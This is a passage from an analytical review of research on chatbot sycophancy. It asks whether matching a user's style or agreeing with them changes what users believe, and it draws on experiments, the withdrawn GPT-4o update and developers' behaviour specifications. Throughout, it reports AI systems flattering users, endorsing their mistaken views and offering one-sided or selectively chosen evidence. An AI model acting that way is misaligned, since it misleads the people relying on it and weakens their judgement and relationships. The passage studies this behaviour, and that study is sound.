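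An experiment could test this by training several copies of one pretrained model on the same example answers, then giving each copy different preference training. One copy would train on ordinary ratings. Another would train on the same ratings with a penalty for endorsing a user's false belief, a correction that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia derive mathematically but did not test. A third would get a bonus for matching the user's function words and no reward for agreeing.

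The researchers would then send every copy the same messages from angry and calm tenants, some of whom think the deduction was theft and some of whom think it was fair, so that style and opinion vary independently. If the penalty for agreement also reduced matching on function words, or the bonus for matching also made the model more agreeable, matching and agreement would share a mechanism. If each kind of training changed only its own target, the two would be largely separate. The hardest part would be detecting agreement reliably, because a reply can support the tenant's view by leaving things out.

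### How this compares with people's motives

A pretrained model learned from text by people who wanted to be liked or understood, so it can reproduce the effects of that wish without having it.

Preference training looks more like seeking approval, but the approval came earlier, from other people. Someone who wants a listener's approval can notice a frown and change course. A chatbot can respond to a complaint in the conversation, but the ratings that shaped its habits were made before the tenant wrote a word. Neither account includes anything like the group identity behind human divergence, as when a speaker exaggerates an accent out of local pride. Tuned Gemma models did sound less like their partners, but this was because they generally used too many conjunctions.

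Kandra and colleagues argue that a model's adaptation should not be called "alignment" in the human sense, since a model has no explicit representation of its partner's language and does not consciously decide to coordinate. The point about conscious decisions is reasonable. But the claim about representation may be too strong if it means that a model has no information about its partner, because models can often infer a user's politics from their chat history.

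### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because ChatGPT had become too flattering. OpenAI had made more use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies when training the update. According to *OpenAI ChatGPT sycophancy update what went wrong*, a news report on the company's explanation, OpenAI thought the ratings had probably made the chatbot more agreeable and memory could make sycophancy worse.

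The update had done well in OpenAI's automated evaluations and in A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users. Some expert testers said the chatbot seemed "slightly off", but the company released the update anyway. It later admitted its evaluations were too limited to catch sycophancy. The good A/B results are not very surprising, since users who enjoy flattery tend to respond well to a flattering chatbot, which biased the test in the same way as the training.

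Thumbs-up ratings also come from the person who asked the question, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia expect feedback to be most biased in that case. The episode supports the preference account but isn't a clean test of it, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and the diagnosis is OpenAI's own.

Another news report, *OpenAI ChatGPT GPT-4o update sycophantic*, describes OpenAI's plans to discourage sycophancy by changing its training and its instructions to the model, and to give users more ways to provide feedback. More feedback would help only if it measured something other than immediate approval. Asking the tenant a month later whether the advice had held up would be more useful than collecting another immediate rating.

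### What developers now ask for

In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how it wants its models to behave. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company dropped most of its detailed rules on style, leaving the model to adapt to what people prefer. The spec sets a stronger default for opinions, under which the model should approach questions objectively unless a user or developer explicitly asks for a particular perspective. The model should not infer such a request from what it thinks they want to hear.

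That distinction is sensible, but it may be hard to train if style and opinion are linked in the model. The revision also adds guidance on using past conversations and memories to understand what people want. Memory profiles made several models more sycophantic, so the model will need to distinguish what a user likes from what a user believes.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" or privately decides what someone "really" wants. In OpenAI's example, a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility, but the user decides whether to send it. With the tenant, the model would mention that an accusation of theft could backfire, then help with the letter if the tenant still wanted to send it. Mowshowitz thinks the new Spec is much like the old one and complains that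 many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they give a model little help with hard cases.

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. The two companies want much the same thing on flattery. Anthropic asks Claude to avoid flattery and white lies and to be tactful without hiding disagreement. It allows Claude to adapt its tone to the setting but wants its values to stay the same.

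These documents describe aims, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). The most recent measurements of sycophancy, by Botas and colleagues, predate OpenAI's revision. Claude Fable 5 scored close to Anthropic's aim in ordinary conversation, but further from it on tasks that took a claim for granted. Botas and colleagues could not measure how much the constitution contributed to either score, because they had no version of Claude trained without it.

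## Does matching a user's style change what the user thinks?

Suppose two chatbots tell a tenant that a landlord without receipts would probably lose in court. One writes the way the tenant does, with an "ugh" and no capital letters, and the other writes like a solicitor. If the tenant believes the first more readily, its style has affected what the tenant thinks.

The argument that matching a user's style changes what the user thinks assumes that it makes people like or trust the speaker more, and that people find a message more convincing when they like or trust its source. If so, a chatbot's claims should be more convincing when it matches the user's style, including claims it repeats from the user. The tenant, for example, might think "it's theft" is better founded once the chatbot has said it too.

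Even if both premises are true, the effect could be tiny. Suppose matching raises trust by 0.3 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of trust moves belief by 0.3 standard deviations. If style affects belief only through trust, matching moves belief by 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09 standard deviations. An experiment would need about 3,900 people to have a good chance of detecting this effect. The premises may also involve different kinds of trust, since the tenant could enjoy a chatbot's company without relying on its legal advice.

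### Does matching earn liking or trust?

Research on people gives the first premise some support. *The Adaptation Paradox* (Brandt and Wang, 2025) reports that pairs and groups whose function words match more closely tend to have better rapport, more cohesion and more stable relationships. These are correlations, and people may talk alike because they already get on. *An End-to-End Conversational Style Matching Agent* (2019) describes research in which pairs with high trust repeated more of each other's terms, but pairs who were more alike in their negative terms trusted each other less. It also describes an experiment in which people liked whichever artificial agent had a conversational style like their own.

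Brandt and Wang tested whether a chatbot could earn the same goodwill by adapting to the user's style. They had 162 American adults chat for ten minutes with a companion chatbot running GPT-4.1 nano. One version always used a "helpful, friendly, and moderately formal" style. For the other, before each reply, software analysed the function words in the user's last five messages and turned the result into an instruction to the chatbot, such as to adopt a casual, friendly tone. Participants didn't know which version they had.

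People found the steady version more satisfying, more personal and more humanlike than the adaptive version. They even rated it higher for adapting to the way they talked, at 4.14 out of 5 compared with 3.74. Trust and rapport didn't differ significantly between the two.

The experiment also tested whether users prefer visible control to hidden mimicry. Some participants saw no picture of the chatbot, some chose one of seven animals, and some described a character for an image generator to draw. Those who had designed a character rated their rapport with the chatbot at 3.96 out of 5, compared with 3.53 for those who had chosen an animal. Brandt and Wang attribute the difference to the act of creating the character. But neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no picture, so it isn't clear whether designing a character raised rapport or choosing an animal lowered it. Brandt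 and Wang tested seven main outcomes, and none of the differences would be statistically significant after a standard correction for multiple tests.

A bigger problem is that the two versions matched users' function words about equally well on average, so participants weren't really comparing a chatbot that matched them with one that didn't. Matching did decline over the conversation with the steady version and held up better with the adaptive one. The similar averages are not very surprising, because models tend to converge on their users' style without instructions. The instructions may also have changed more than the degree of matching. For instance, a user who wrote curtly may have got a curter companion. The experiment is reasonable evidence that telling a chatbot to adapt its tone can backfire, but it provides little evidence about the effects of matching itself.

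Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) ran a larger test of similarity in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*. They had 1,000 people discuss a topic such as space exploration with a version of GPT-5 for three to five minutes. They instructed the model to write like an extrovert or an introvert, and to argue for or against the topic. People trusted the model more when it shared their opinion, and found it warmer, more competent and more persuasive. Sharing their personality made little or no difference. Introverts trusted the introverted version less, the opposite of what the first premise predicts. However, extroversion is only one part of style, and the model played a fixed character instead of copying the user.

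There is better evidence that people like a chatbot with a warm tone. In the embassy experiment by Derner and colleagues, 312 people got directions from either a warm or a businesslike chatbot. Those with the warm one rated their satisfaction about six points higher on a scale from 19 to 133, a small to moderate difference. More of them also found the embassy (76% compared with 62%). But the warm chatbot repeated instructions when people seemed confused and sometimes commented on landmarks, so its tone may not explain their success.

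Another 158 people followed written directions without a chatbot, and they did best. People who found the embassy were not significantly more satisfied than those who didn't, so satisfaction was a poor measure of whether the chatbot had helped. Frequent chatbot users were more satisfied but less successful. Derner and colleagues did not measure trust or belief. The warm chatbot was also warm to everyone, so this is evidence about the effects of friendliness rather than matching.

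### Why an adaptive chatbot can seem unstable

Brandt and Wang suspect that the adaptive chatbot seemed inconsistent. *Navigating the Synchrony–Stability Frontier in Adaptive Chatbots* (Brandt, 2025) gives an example of how this could happen. A user begins, "I wish to understand the scope of our discussion," and then writes, "lol ok nvm. u good?" A chatbot that fully copies the user goes from formal English to "yo im good! just chillin" in a single turn. If it adapts more gradually, it replies, "Haha, of course. I'm doing well, thanks for asking."

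Brandt simulated this trade-off using messages from the companion chatbot experiment. Each message's style became a list of eight numbers, for features such as informality, sentence length and emotional language. The gradual method sets the chatbot's next style to

(1 − α) × its previous style + α × the user's current style

where α, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly it adapts. Suppose the chatbot scores 2 out of 10 for informality and the user jumps to 10. A chatbot that copies fully also jumps to 10. With α at 0.25, it moves to 4, then to 5.5 if the user stays at 10. Brandt's preferred version also limits how far the style can move in one turn.

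The table shows how closely each version matched the user's style and its own style from the turn before. A score of 1 means the same pattern of style, and 0 means no resemblance.

| Version | Match with the user | Match with its own last turn |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the user fully | 1.000 | 0.542 |
| Adapts gradually, with a limit | 0.829 | 0.878 |
| Never adapts | 0.079 | 1.000 |

Gradual adaptation made the chatbot's style much steadier and reduced its matching by only 17%. The chatbot also switched between formal, neutral and informal language less often, in 9% of turns instead of about 25%.

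The simulation behind these figures assumes that a chatbot can produce exactly the style it aims for. When Brandt had GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Sonnet 4 write the replies, gradual adaptation still made them steadier, but only by 0.13 and 0.16, and it reduced matching by 0.08 for each model. The trade-off is therefore probably real but smaller than the simulation suggests.

Instability in the adaptive chatbot's style is a plausible explanation for why people disliked it, but this is untested because nobody rated the simulated replies. A chatbot that fully copies its user's style varies exactly as much as the user does, and people may not find that much variation jarring. The chatbot in the live experiment also based its style on five messages instead of one, which should have smoothed out some of the jumps. Testing the explanation would require giving people chatbots that match their style equally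 well and differ only in how steady their style is.

### Does trust make a chatbot more persuasive?

Trust that a chatbot has earned by being useful does seem to make it more persuasive. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that a helpful track record had this effect for an AI adviser but not for human advisers. A track record is a sensible reason to believe someone. The argument about style, however, depends on people being persuaded by trust that comes from the chatbot's manner, and the evidence for that is mixed.

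In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people each talk with one of eight chatbots about giving to charity. Each chatbot was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. People's trust in their chatbot predicted their decisions about donating, as the second premise would suggest, but changing the chatbot's manner did not significantly change those decisions. People trusted the pessimistic chatbots less but tended to give more after talking to them. Perhaps generous people think better of whoever is asking, in which case trust would predict donations without causing them. Pessimism might also make the need seem more urgent, which could hide a real effect of trust.

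General trust in AI is not a good predictor either. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had chatbots try to persuade 274 people to donate to charity, hand over money for no stated cause or choose a particular hotel. Each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale multiplied the odds of success by an estimated 1.12 (plausible range 0.90 to 1.39), which is compatible with no effect or a modest one. The scale also measured trust in AI as a whole, and the tenant might distrust chatbots in general but trust a familiar one.

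Experiments that vary how much a chatbot agrees with people also show that the chatbots people like more are not always more persuasive. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports that people used warmer words for a chatbot that always agreed with them, but more of them changed their opinions after talking to one that always disagreed (59% compared with 33%). Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found that people trusted a chatbot less when it was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, but changed their opinions roughly as often.

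The best evidence that a chatbot's manner can affect what people accept comes from an experiment in *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), in which 199 people were asked six factual questions, such as when a country first recognised internet access as a human right. A warm or neutral chatbot suggested an answer to each question, and half its answers were wrong. People could check the answers online, but they still agreed with the wrong ones more often when the chatbot was warm.

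This result is worrying, especially because Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warm made them less accurate. A warm chatbot could be wrong more often and more convincing when it is wrong. But the chatbot in the quiz was friendly to everyone and did not match each person's style. Most people also have no firm opinion about the history of internet rights, so participants had little reason to resist a friendly suggestion. The tenant already has a view of the landlord, which might be much harder to change.

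### Rapport and opinion in a spoken conversation

The feminism experiment by Frantzi and colleagues tested opinions that people already held. Its 616 participants rated their view from 0 (feminism has not gone far enough) to 10 (it has gone too far), before and after the experiment. Three groups talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes on average. In one group, the model was not instructed to take a side. In the other two, it was instructed to maintain one of the two positions if it could, but not to persuade anyone. A fourth group only recorded their own views.

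A judge model then checked each transcript for "social sycophancy", meaning excessive validation or heavily softened disagreement. The table shows each group's average shift compared with the people who had only recorded their views.

| GPT-4o's position | Average shift in opinion | Sycophantic conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Not far enough | 0.96 towards "not far enough" | 87.4% |
| None assigned | 0.37 towards "not far enough" | 98.2% |
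| Too far | 0.38 towards "too far" | 86.9% |

Opinions moved towards whichever position GPT-4o was assigned, and towards feminism when it was assigned none. GPT-4o was sycophantic at almost the same rate in the two groups where it had an assigned position, but one group's opinions moved more than twice as far as the other's. Something else must explain that difference, and it may be the quality of the arguments. When GPT-4o argued for more feminism, it brought in new facts or examples in 98% of conversations and usually addressed the reasons people had given. When it argued that feminism had gone too far, it hedged far more and addressed the reasons of only 24.5% of those who disagreed with it. Good arguments for that side may have been harder to find.

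Within the groups, sycophancy was not associated with opinion change, but it was strongly associated with people feeling that GPT-4o was closer to their own views, enjoying the conversation more and finding the model more persuasive. Ratings of persuasiveness were a poor guide to whether people had been persuaded, because they didn't differ significantly between the groups even though the groups' opinions had moved by very different amounts.

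If the null result is right, it weakens the argument that matching a user's style changes what they think, because rapport would make a conversation pleasant without making it convincing. But the result is uncertain, because only about 40 of the 452 conversations lacked sycophancy, and probably only two or three of those were with the version that had no assigned position. The estimated effect on opinion was −0.05 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.54 to 0.44, which doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one from talking to the uninstructed GPT-4o at all.

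Errors by the judge model could also have hidden an effect. Across everything it coded, it agreed with a human coder 92% of the time. But a judge that called every conversation sycophantic would have been right about 90% of the time, so the 92% agreement doesn't show that the model could identify the few conversations that weren't. Its verdicts were closely related to how people felt, though, so they can't have been mostly noise.

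An average could also hide the effect people worry about most, which is that sycophancy hardens everyone's existing view. Feminists would move one way and their critics the other, and the two shifts could cancel out. Frantzi and colleagues checked for this and found no sign of it. Their estimate was slightly in the opposite direction, and its confidence interval suggests sycophancy pushed people at opposite ends of the scale apart by about half a point at most. This test is more informative than the average, but it could miss some hardening, because people already at the end of the scale can't move further out and someone can become more certain without changing position.

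The most serious limitation is that the study did not assign sycophancy at random. GPT-4o may have been more deferential to people who seemed stubborn. If stubborn people also change their minds less, the comparison could have missed a real effect of sycophancy. Frantzi and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the result as descriptive rather than causal. Social sycophancy also mostly involves agreement and tact, so the study is only indirect evidence about the effects of matching a user's wording.

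### An experiment that would separate style from agreement

A direct test would vary matching and agreement independently. Each participant would state an opinion, rate their certainty, and then talk to one of four chatbots. In the tenant's case, one chatbot would call the deduction theft in the tenant's own style and another would call it theft in a different style. The other two would say the deduction was probably legal, one in each style. Afterwards, participants would state their opinion and certainty again and rate how much they trusted the chatbot.

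It is hard to design an experiment that changes a chatbot's style without changing anything else. One solution is to have a model write each reply in plain language, then have a second model rewrite it to match the style of either the participant or someone else in the study. The matching and non-matching chatbots would then be equally warm, formal and talkative on average. Judges who don't know which replies were matched to the participant could check that the rewriting didn't change the claims. The style should also change gradually, so that sudden slang doesn't put people off.

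If the argument is right, matching should make the chatbot more convincing whatever it says. A chatbot that matched the tenant's style would make the tenant more certain about the theft if it agreed, and more willing to accept that the deduction was legal if it said so. Matching could then help correct mistakes as well as reinforce them. If matching made a difference only when the chatbot agreed, general trust would be a poor explanation, and matching would seem to strengthen the effect of agreement instead.

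The experiment would need about 800 people to detect an overall effect of style matching of 0.2 standard deviations. It would need about 3,100 to detect a difference of that size between the effect when the model agrees with the user and the effect when it disagrees.

No published study appears to have run this experiment in full. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, came close, but they varied praise instead of matching. They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with GPT-4o, which either took the user's side or stayed balanced, in either a complimentary or a neutral tone. There was no significant overall change in attitudes. Sun and Wang also counted how many people with an initial opinion kept it or held it more strongly afterwards:

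| GPT-4o's stance | Complimentary tone | Neutral tone |
|---|---|---|
| Took the user's side | 67.9% | 72.9% |
| Stayed balanced | 60.4% | 57.1% |

Stance seems to matter more than tone, but each group had roughly 56 people, so a gap of five percentage points is only about three people. The figures also include people whose opinion stayed the same, so they don't show that anyone's view became more extreme. Participants also barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the complimentary version 4.97 for friendliness and praise on a seven-point scale and the neutral one 4.81.

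The clearest finding was that when GPT-4o was complimentary, people found it less authentic if it took their side than if it stayed balanced. When its tone was neutral, they found it more authentic if it took their side. Of the people whose chatbot both praised them and agreed with them, 26 expressed scepticism in their comments, and one compared it to a "yes man". A man whose chatbot agreed in a neutral tone noticed the agreement but put it down to his own arguments: "I think I was making good points about the future of driverless cars". If matching a user's style works like praise, a chatbot that agrees with the tenant by saying "ugh, what a snake" might be less convincing than one that agrees in flat, formal prose.

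## Does agreement from a chatbot strengthen a user's beliefs?

Researchers have tested the effect of agreement much more directly than the effect of style, by randomly assigning people to chatbots that agree with them or don't. These experiments measure beliefs, confidence and intentions, which can change separately. The tenant's belief is where they would place the deduction on a scale from "perfectly fair" to "outright theft". Their confidence is how sure they are of that position, and their intention is what they plan to do, such as sue the landlord or apologise to him.

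Testing whether agreement strengthens beliefs requires a neutral comparison group. Suppose some tenants who think their landlord stole from them talk to a chatbot that agrees, while others talk to one that takes the landlord's side. If the first group ends up more convinced of the theft, the agreement may have strengthened their belief, or the disagreement may have weakened the other group's. To find out which, researchers need a third group that talks to a chatbot about something else or doesn't use one at all.

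### Political attitudes

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people for *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and their certainty about it, before and after a short conversation with GPT-4o. One version of the chatbot had instructions to validate the person's view, another to question it, and a third had no special instructions. A control group talked with a chatbot about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment repeated this with GPT-5 and 1,019 people, on abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

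Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that conversations with a validating chatbot increased the extremity of people's views by 2.68 percentage points and their certainty by 4.04. A disagreeable chatbot lowered both, reducing extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group.

The shifts were small, roughly like moving from 80 to 83 on a 100-point scale, although they came from a single brief conversation. The agreeable and disagreeable chatbots' effects on extremity differed by almost 5 points, nearly half of which was because the disagreeable chatbot made people more moderate. Without the group that talked about pets, the effect of agreement could have looked almost twice as large as it was.

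The third experiment, with 1,183 people and three models, tested which aspect of agreement changed people's views. Some chatbots supplied facts, while others only validated or disagreed. When chatbots supplied facts, people who talked to an agreeable one ended up with more extreme views than people who talked to a disagreeable one. Without facts, there was no significant difference. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

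As Iyer reports it, the evidence is that one gap was significant and the other wasn't, which is weaker than showing that the two gaps differ. But it fits the feminism experiment, in which GPT-4o changed opinions most when it almost always added new facts or examples. On this account, a chatbot that listed only the landlord's failings would shift the tenant's views more than one that only told the tenant they were right.

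People are also unlikely to correct for one-sided facts that they don't recognise as one-sided. Rathje and colleagues found that people saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

### Being in the right

Studies of personal disputes found larger effects but used a less informative comparison. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. The 2025 version (Cheng and colleagues) describes two of them in detail. In one, 804 people read about a dispute from the Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. They then read an AI reply that either endorsed the poster's behaviour or agreed with the forum that the poster was in the wrong, and answered questions as if they were the poster. In the other, 800 people recalled a conflict from their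 own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot.

Everyone then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were in the sycophantic group, on seven-point scales, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Someone else's dispute | Their own conflict |
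|---|---|---|
| Belief: how right they had been | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Intention: willingness to repair things | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

The paper describes the first outcome as people's "conviction" of being right, but a rating of how right someone was measures what people believe, not how sure they are. The smaller effects for people's own conflicts are not very surprising, because people usually have a settled view of those, while someone who has just read about a stranger's quarrel has little to go on except the chatbot's reply.

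Neither experiment included a group that didn't use AI. In the experiment with other people's disputes, the table compares being told "you were right" with being told "you were wrong", so some of the two-point gap probably comes from people accepting the criticism. The experiments show that the chatbot's position can change what people believe about a conflict, but not how much its agreement strengthened beliefs they already held.

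Cheng and colleagues also examined why people became less willing to make amends. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the dispute or consider that person's perspective. This is perspective sycophancy, and it resembles the one-sided facts in the political experiments, since both work by omission. But the replies also openly endorsed the user, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the omission from that of the endorsement.

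The effect of agreement did not depend on a friendly style. It held whether the replies about other people's disputes sounded human or like a machine. An endorsement in flat prose could therefore still persuade a user that they had behaved well.

### How true examples can mislead

A chatbot can strengthen a mistaken belief even if everything it tells the user is true. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) showed how this happens using a version of a 1960 puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. The player sees the numbers 2-4-6 and has to guess the rule behind them. In this version, the rule was that all three numbers are even.

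Suppose a player thinks there is a 60% chance that the rule is "even numbers that go up by two" and a 40% chance that it is just "even numbers". The player tells the chatbot the first guess, and the chatbot offers 8-10-12 as another example.

If the chatbot had picked that example at random from all the sequences that obey the rule, the example would be strong evidence for the guess. All sequences that obey the narrow rule go up by two, while only one in ten of those that obey the broad rule might do so. The odds in favor of the narrow rule would therefore rise from 60:40 to 60:4, and the player should become 94% sure of it. A second such example would raise that to 99%.

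But the chatbot chose 8-10-12 because it fitted the guess, and would have chosen it whichever rule was correct. So the example is no evidence, and the player should still be 60% sure. A random example would probably have been something like 2-8-14, which would have ruled out the guess.

Mistaking the chatbot's examples for a fair sample is enough to mislead even a player who isn't biased or stubborn. Batista and Griffiths also prove that a group of such players gets no closer to the truth on average if each player states a rule with probability equal to their confidence in it and the chatbot picks random examples of that rule. In this case, players who state the narrow rule become surer of it. Most of those who state the broad rule see something like 2-8-14 and become sure of the broad rule instead. The average probability that players give the narrow rule stays at exactly 60%, even though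 nearly all of them feel they have learned something. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) applies similar reasoning to repeated agreement.

Batista and Griffiths then had 557 people play three rounds with GPT-5.1 and rate, from 0 to 100, how likely their current guess was to be right. These are the results for four of the five versions of the chatbot:

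| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about examples | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

Confirming examples raised confidence only modestly. The much bigger difference is that people who saw random examples lost most of their confidence. About 70% of them still didn't find the rule, but they generally realised that their guess was doubtful. So the main harm in this experiment was that agreeable examples spared people the doubt that fair evidence would have caused. (More people dropped out of the random group before giving a final rating, 16% compared with 2% of the group with confirming examples, but that is far too few to explain a gap of 66 points.)

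GPT-5.1 had about the same effect without instructions as it did when told to confirm people's guesses. A tendency to please users could explain this, but so could the fact that 8-10-12 is the most obvious way to continue from 2-4-6. Praise didn't seem to be the problem. The fifth version validated people enthusiastically but had no instructions about which examples to choose, and 11.8% of its players found the rule.

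The puzzle took about five minutes and nobody had a personal stake in the answer, so the effects may differ in size in real disputes, but the same reasoning applies. If the tenant asks for cases in which landlords had to return a deposit, the chatbot could supply ten real ones. These would make the tenant more confident of winning without showing how often tenants lose.

### Agreement with the same instructions on tone

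A chatbot told to validate people will probably also sound warmer, and people in the quiz experiment accepted more wrong answers from a warm chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) gave all their chatbots the same instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style to separate the effects of agreement and tone. The chatbots differed only in how they responded to people's views. The sycophantic one supported those views, the neutral one presented several perspectives without taking a side, and the third challenged them. All three ran on GPT-4o, which tends to agree with people, so the researchers used a second pass to remove affirming language from the neutral chatbot's replies.

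If the sycophantic and neutral chatbots had the same tone, friendliness can't explain a difference in their effects. Being contradicted can't explain it either, because the neutral chatbot didn't argue with anyone. But the chatbots probably differed somewhat in warmth as well as agreement. The same instructions don't guarantee the same tone, and removing a phrase such as "you were right to be upset" also removes some warmth.

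The five studies involved 3,075 people. In the longest, 1,364 Americans were assigned to one of the three chatbots or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks, mostly about things that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than people with the challenging one, but not significantly more than people with the neutral one. Their certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks.

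This is probably the best evidence against the idea that agreement steadily makes people surer of themselves. There was no significant difference, even though a neutral chatbot that presents several perspectives might make people less certain and so exaggerate the apparent effect of agreement. However, the participants discussed personal dilemmas, on which they may not have had firm opinions. The chatbots also kept no memory of earlier conversations, so they couldn't build on what a person had already told them.

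In a separate study of 391 people, participants had a single conversation and rated the sycophantic chatbot 0.39 standard deviations higher than the neutral one for giving them confidence and clarity about what to do next. This looks like a conflicting result, but they were rating the chatbot's support. The tenant could find a chatbot reassuring without becoming any surer that the deduction was theft.

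Other beliefs didn't change much either. Rathje and colleagues had found that sycophantic chatbots made people more likely to consider themselves better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant difference between the sycophantic and neutral groups after three weeks on a similar measure, or in intellectual humility. They also ran a study in which 1,099 people had a single conversation about a conflict. The sycophantic chatbot didn't make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than the neutral one did. This suggests that some of the effect Cheng and colleagues found came from comparing the sycophantic chatbot with a critical one, although Cheng and colleagues asked people how right they had been, not how much the other person was to blame.

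Sycophancy strengthened people's intentions to act on the chatbot's advice, compared with the other two chatbots. People who used the sycophantic chatbot also had a weaker preference for asking friends and family for advice instead of the chatbot, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, than the neutral group.

The study's clearest effects were on relationships. People in the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, although they spent about as much time with others. In another of the studies, 592 people who had a single sycophantic conversation expected it to take slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand their situation. These effects are little evidence of a change in political or factual beliefs, because a person could start to find friends less understanding without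 becoming more convinced of their own views.

### Do ordinary chatbots agree enough to matter?

Researchers often instruct the chatbots they study to be sycophantic, which may make them more agreeable than the ones people normally use. In the political experiments, GPT-4o without special instructions didn't significantly increase the extremity of users' views. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that an ordinary level of sycophancy moved people away from their first inclination, which is a more serious objection to the claim that agreement strengthens beliefs.

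In the experiment, 1,510 Americans each faced ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how much money to share with a stranger, how to invest, or whether to support a policy that raised incomes but caused inflation. People first indicated which way they were leaning. They then made some of their decisions without a chatbot, some after talking to an ordinary one for a few minutes, and some after talking to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

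Suppose people leaning towards generosity would give the stranger $2 on average and people leaning the other way would give 50 cents. If a chatbot reinforced everyone's leaning, that gap of $1.50 would widen. Conlon and Schwardmann measured how the gap changed across all thirty decisions:

| Chatbot | Arguments supporting the user's leaning | Change in the gap compared with no chatbot |
|---|---|---|
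| Ordinary | 62% | −0.22 standard deviations |
| More sycophantic | 77% | −0.03 standard deviations (not significant) |

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic by this measure and also flattered people, but it still brought the two groups closer together. Extra sycophancy cancelled that benefit but did not push the groups further apart than if people had decided alone. Yet 82.3% of the 249 experts Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap.

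This is probably because people learn more from arguments they had overlooked. If a chatbot gives the tenant three arguments they already knew and then mentions that the oven was dirty, the point about the oven may influence them most. The ordinary chatbot made people more accurate on questions with a right answer, which supports this explanation. The share of supporting arguments best predicted the effect on decisions, followed by open agreement and then flattery, which also suggests that what a chatbot leaves out matters more than how much it praises the user.

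After talking to the ordinary chatbot, people became 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations more confident that they had made the best decision, even though their decisions had moved away from their first leaning. So a user who feels more confident after a conversation may be more confident in a different view from the one they started with.

These results suggest that an agreeable chatbot does not necessarily harden people's views. They also show that comparing a sycophantic chatbot only with a less sycophantic one can be misleading. Comparing the two chatbots in the table would have suggested that sycophancy drives people apart, when its main effect was to stop them from moving closer together.

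The experiment mostly measured choices rather than beliefs, though, and few people are strongly attached to their view of a lottery ticket's value. People may be more willing to listen to the other side about investments than about abortion. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and non-moral decisions, or between subjective and objective ones, but they didn't ask about polarising issues like those Rathje and colleagues used.

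The objection also doesn't apply equally to every study. Cheng and colleagues checked that the sycophantic chatbot in their live conversations endorsed people's behaviour about as often as commercial models did, so it wasn't unusually agreeable for 2025. In the number puzzle, the chatbot without instructions misled people about as much as one told to confirm their guesses. An ordinary chatbot may therefore add useful arguments to some conversations and only confirming examples to others.

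Naveed and Fain's experiment also suggests that people respond similarly to ordinary and sycophantic chatbots. Two hundred people each discussed policies such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Their opinions became stronger in 28.3% of discussions with the ordinary version and 26.4% with the most sycophantic one, compared with 19.0% for the version told to put accuracy first. People lost confidence in 13.9% of discussions with that version and 3.6% with the ordinary one. But average confidence rose by a similar amount with all four versions, and the groups of about 50 people were too small to detect effects like those in the political experiments.

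### Do people prefer agreeable chatbots?

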